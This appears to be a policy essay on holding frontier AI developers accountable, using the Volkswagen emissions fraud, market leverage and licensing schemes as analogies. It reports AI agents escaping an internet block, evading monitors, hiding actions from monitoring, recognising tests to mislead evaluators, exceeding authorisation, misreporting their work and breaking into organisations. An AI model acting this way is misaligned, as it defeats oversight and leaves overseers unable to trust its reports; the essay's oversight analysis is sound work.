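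The calculation also assumes a one-time decision by a company that cares only about its average outcome. *ECO/CPO-DAG* notes that repeated dealings and a dislike of risk strengthen deterrence, while a gain that outlasts one transaction weakens it. For example, a developer that releases early may win customers who stay for years. Its executives may also fear lawsuits, or want to avoid harming people regardless of the fine.

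Inspection can also be strong enough to deter cheating but too weak to catch it reliably. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to limit their AI development. If inspectors find secret projects at a rate m, a project stays hidden for a period w with probability e^(−mw). In the paper's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take about six times as much inspection. Inspection can also become so burdensome that a country refuses to join, and a developer that admits evaluators voluntarily could likewise turn them away.

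### How regulators got Volkswagen to confess

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how a small outside group can discredit a large company's false claims when a third party controls whether the company may sell its product. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, wanted to show that diesel cars could run cleanly, and hired a team at West Virginia University to test some. Time's *The Man Who Brought Down Volkswagen* puts the grant at $69,000, including fuel. The team, from the university's centre CAFEE, tested three cars on the road and in the laboratory between March and May 2013 (CAFEE, 2019).

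Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed. Their software detected official tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. The Congressional Research Service points out that the third car, a BMW, met its targets, so the standard was achievable.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2015) reports that after the study came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical issues and unexpected driving conditions. In December it began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars. California's regulators tested the fix in the spring and summer of 2015 and found limited improvement. In August they and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Volkswagen they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the emissions. On September 3 the company admitted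 what it had done.

Associated Press' *VW executive* (2015) reports that Volkswagen confessed only when regulators withheld approval. The company had resisted for more than 15 months after the study, but it confessed within weeks of the refusal. The retests probably contributed by leaving the company with few plausible excuses.

The threat of fines had not deterred Volkswagen. The maximum for selling an uncertified car was $37,500, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the first notice of violation. But the EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year itself, and companies usually negotiated much smaller penalties. According to the Congressional Research Service, for example, the government sued Toyota for $58 billion and settled for a $34 million penalty and other measures. Volkswagen did eventually pay heavily. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists a $2.8 billion criminal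 penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, on top of a $14.7 billion settlement that included buying back cars.

As with Volkswagen, a small team that examines an AI model in ordinary use can expose faults that official tests miss. A model that recognises a test can mislead evaluators much as the cars' software did. A developer also needs to keep releasing new models, so delaying the next one would hurt its business. Ewing (2016), in *Researchers Who Exposed VW Gain Little Reward From Success*, found the West Virginia team still struggling to pay its staff, a position that may be familiar to AI evaluators.

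Other features of the Volkswagen case don't carry over to AI. Outsiders can't obtain a company's internal model the way anyone can rent a Volkswagen. Honest behaviour in an AI agent has no numerical limit like the one for nitrogen oxides. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat. Most importantly, American officials don't certify AI models, so they have no certificate to withhold.

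Regulators had certified the affected cars from the 2009 model year on because the cars passed the standard tests, so certification alone did not stop the fraud. The regulators' control over permission to sell gave them leverage, but they needed the university's finding to know when to use it.

Italy provides a small precedent for AI. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million only in December 2024, and OpenAI contested the fine. The order to stop got results faster than the fine, although privacy notices are much easier to change than a model's behaviour.

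### Suppliers, insurers and customers

Cloud and chip companies could stop a developer faster than any court. A developer that rents its computing power can't train or serve a model if the supplier cuts off access. Microsoft used this power in September 2025, though not against an AI developer. It disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit, seven weeks after journalists reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Cloud companies could also report on developers to the government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making them report foreign customers who train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity.

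But suppliers have little reason to act against their largest customers. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic. Google also makes its own AI chips, so no outside cloud company could cut Google off. And a supplier that can cut off a dominant developer is also a dominant company, with few checks on how it uses that power.

Insurers act more slowly, usually when a policy comes up for renewal, but they can charge careless developers more. If a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss, an insurer has to charge more than $10 million a year to cover it. A developer that halves the risk could save about $5 million a year, enough to pay for a thorough audit. Insurers could also refuse to cover developers that haven't had one.

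In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule on such requests quickly and to require AI companies that sell to them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. But insurers have few past losses from which to estimate the risk, and no policy could cover a global catastrophe. A rich developer can also do without insurance unless a law or a customer requires it.

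Large customers can refuse to buy. In March 2024 the US House of Representatives barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because the assistant might leak House data to unapproved cloud services. Microsoft said it was preparing a version that met government security requirements, and in September 2025 the House announced that it would start using Copilot. Brundage and colleagues propose making audits a condition of public contracts, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence. A government can introduce this condition in its next contract, without waiting for a new law on AI.

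Buyers mainly protect themselves, though. The House cared about its own data and had no particular reason to ask about a model that Microsoft's engineers used internally. A government can also push a developer to loosen its restrictions. In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and moved to cut the company off when it refused.

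### Investors, employees and publication

Investors can act within days, as OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and was responsible for holding him to account, but investors and staff had enough leverage to reverse its decision.

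Investors might want more caution if they expected an accident to destroy the company's value. But they would bear only part of the harm from an accident, and they receive much of the profit from an early release. Employees often own shares too, so their interests can be similar.

Employees still know things that outsiders can't easily find out, and they are hard to replace. In May 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Within about a week OpenAI released former employees from them. Employees' documents and the press coverage both mattered. Employees who speak out still take a large risk, and Illinois's whistleblower protection does not begin until 2027.

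Publication alone can work even faster when the fault is easy to see. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users began posting examples of it flattering them and endorsing obviously bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update within four days. Anyone could reproduce the fault, it embarrassed the company, and OpenAI could restore the previous version. None of these conditions would hold for a report on weak monitoring inside a company.

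### What prompted the pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two causes, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber risk. An outsider had made the incident public, and the evidence about Astra came from OpenAI's own assessment. METR and Redwood published their investigation eight days after OpenAI announced the pause, so it can't have been the trigger.

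OpenAI said that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research, and Help Net Security reports that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it watches. Altman presented the pause as fulfilling a commitment to step in when capabilities outpace safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. He also called for common safety standards across the industry. A company that pauses alone risks falling behind its rivals, and the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI with Meta.

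Another incident led to the September pause. On September 20 an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If this alert counted as serious, the response took much longer than OpenAI's 30-minute rule allows. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped any other use of them with tools.

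OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and routes to the internet, which the company says it closed. It says it found no easy route that an agent could have used without being detected by its monitors.

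Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on October 22, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood published the results of an earlier pilot review. The reviewers had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

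OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the clearest case of a company acting on its own tests. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of its work. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

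UK AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks on September 28, the same day the news of the shelved model broke. The two models' faults are similar, and OpenAI may have seen AISI's results early, so the outside tests could have made it look harder at the next version. But OpenAI credits only its internal tests. It could also still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it was giving up only an improvement, which made caution easier. Customers would probably have noticed these faults themselves, since an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one.

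Anthropic's decisions had similar causes. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations after its own tests showed how well the model could find and exploit software flaws. In August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, so those break-ins seem the most likely cause.

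No outside evaluator's report clearly caused any of these decisions. Outsiders had the most influence when they were the victims, and the companies' own tests and alerts prompted most of the other decisions. The developers also decided for themselves when they had done enough to resume. It is reassuring that the companies were willing to act on some bad news, but less clear what would happen if managers disagreed with an outsider's warning.

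### Release by default or by consent

In most current arrangements, evaluators may test a model and object, but the developer can still launch on schedule unless someone with legal authority intervenes. Under release by consent, the developer has to wait until an outsider approves.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed scheme of this kind for frontier AI. It also reports that Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI supported testing before release as part of licensing, and that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also called for a licensing regime. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework that included licences and gave regulators the power to audit applicants.

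If a developer can release a model unless the auditor objects, it can benefit from answering questions slowly, because the auditor may run out of time. Requiring the auditor's approval before release removes that benefit, since every unanswered question then delays the developer's own product. Volkswagen could keep offering new explanations while its cars were on sale, but not once its 2016 models were held up for lack of certificates.

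However, a reviewer will sometimes block safe models. In a hypothetical year, 5 of 100 releases are dangerous. The reviewer recognises 80% of the dangerous models, wrongly rejects 10% of the safe ones, and finishes half of all reviews before the planned launch.

| Outcome | Release by default | Release by consent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Safe models wrongly rejected | About 5 of 95 | About 10 of 95 |
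| Releases delayed by late reviews | None | 50 |

In this invented example, requiring consent stops two more dangerous models but also causes about five more wrongful rejections and 50 late reviews. That trade-off would be worth making if the danger were an attack on a power grid, but not if it were an occasional rude answer. A wrongly blocked model might have helped doctors or repaired insecure software, and the people who would have benefited may never know what they missed. Officials also tend to get more blame for approving something harmful than for blocking something useful, which makes them too cautious. Large companies can survive a long review more easily than small ones, so licensing could entrench the dominant developers.

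Approval before public release would also miss the model behind the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already argued that licences for deployment might be inadequate, because thieves could steal a model before release and a company could use a model privately and sell only what it produced. It therefore suggested licences for development as well. Before a training run, though, a reviewer has no finished model to test and can judge only the plans for security, monitoring and stopping the run. A regulator could require further approval before the company gives the model access to its internal systems or restarts training after an incident.

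A developer can also give people inside the company the power to refuse. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, a safety committee of its nonprofit's board can halt a release. This is stronger than advice, but the committee is part of OpenAI and must rely largely on what the company's staff tell it.

American merger law is a compromise between the two designs. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials don't respond, the merger can go ahead. If they ask for more information, the waiting period lasts until 30 days after the companies supply it. Officials who still object must then ask a court to block the deal. A similar rule for AI would limit how long a slow reviewer could hold up a safe model, and developers would no longer gain by stalling. In the invented case of the model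 that turned off its logging, the auditor would ask for the server records, and the three weeks to release would not start until the developer produced them.
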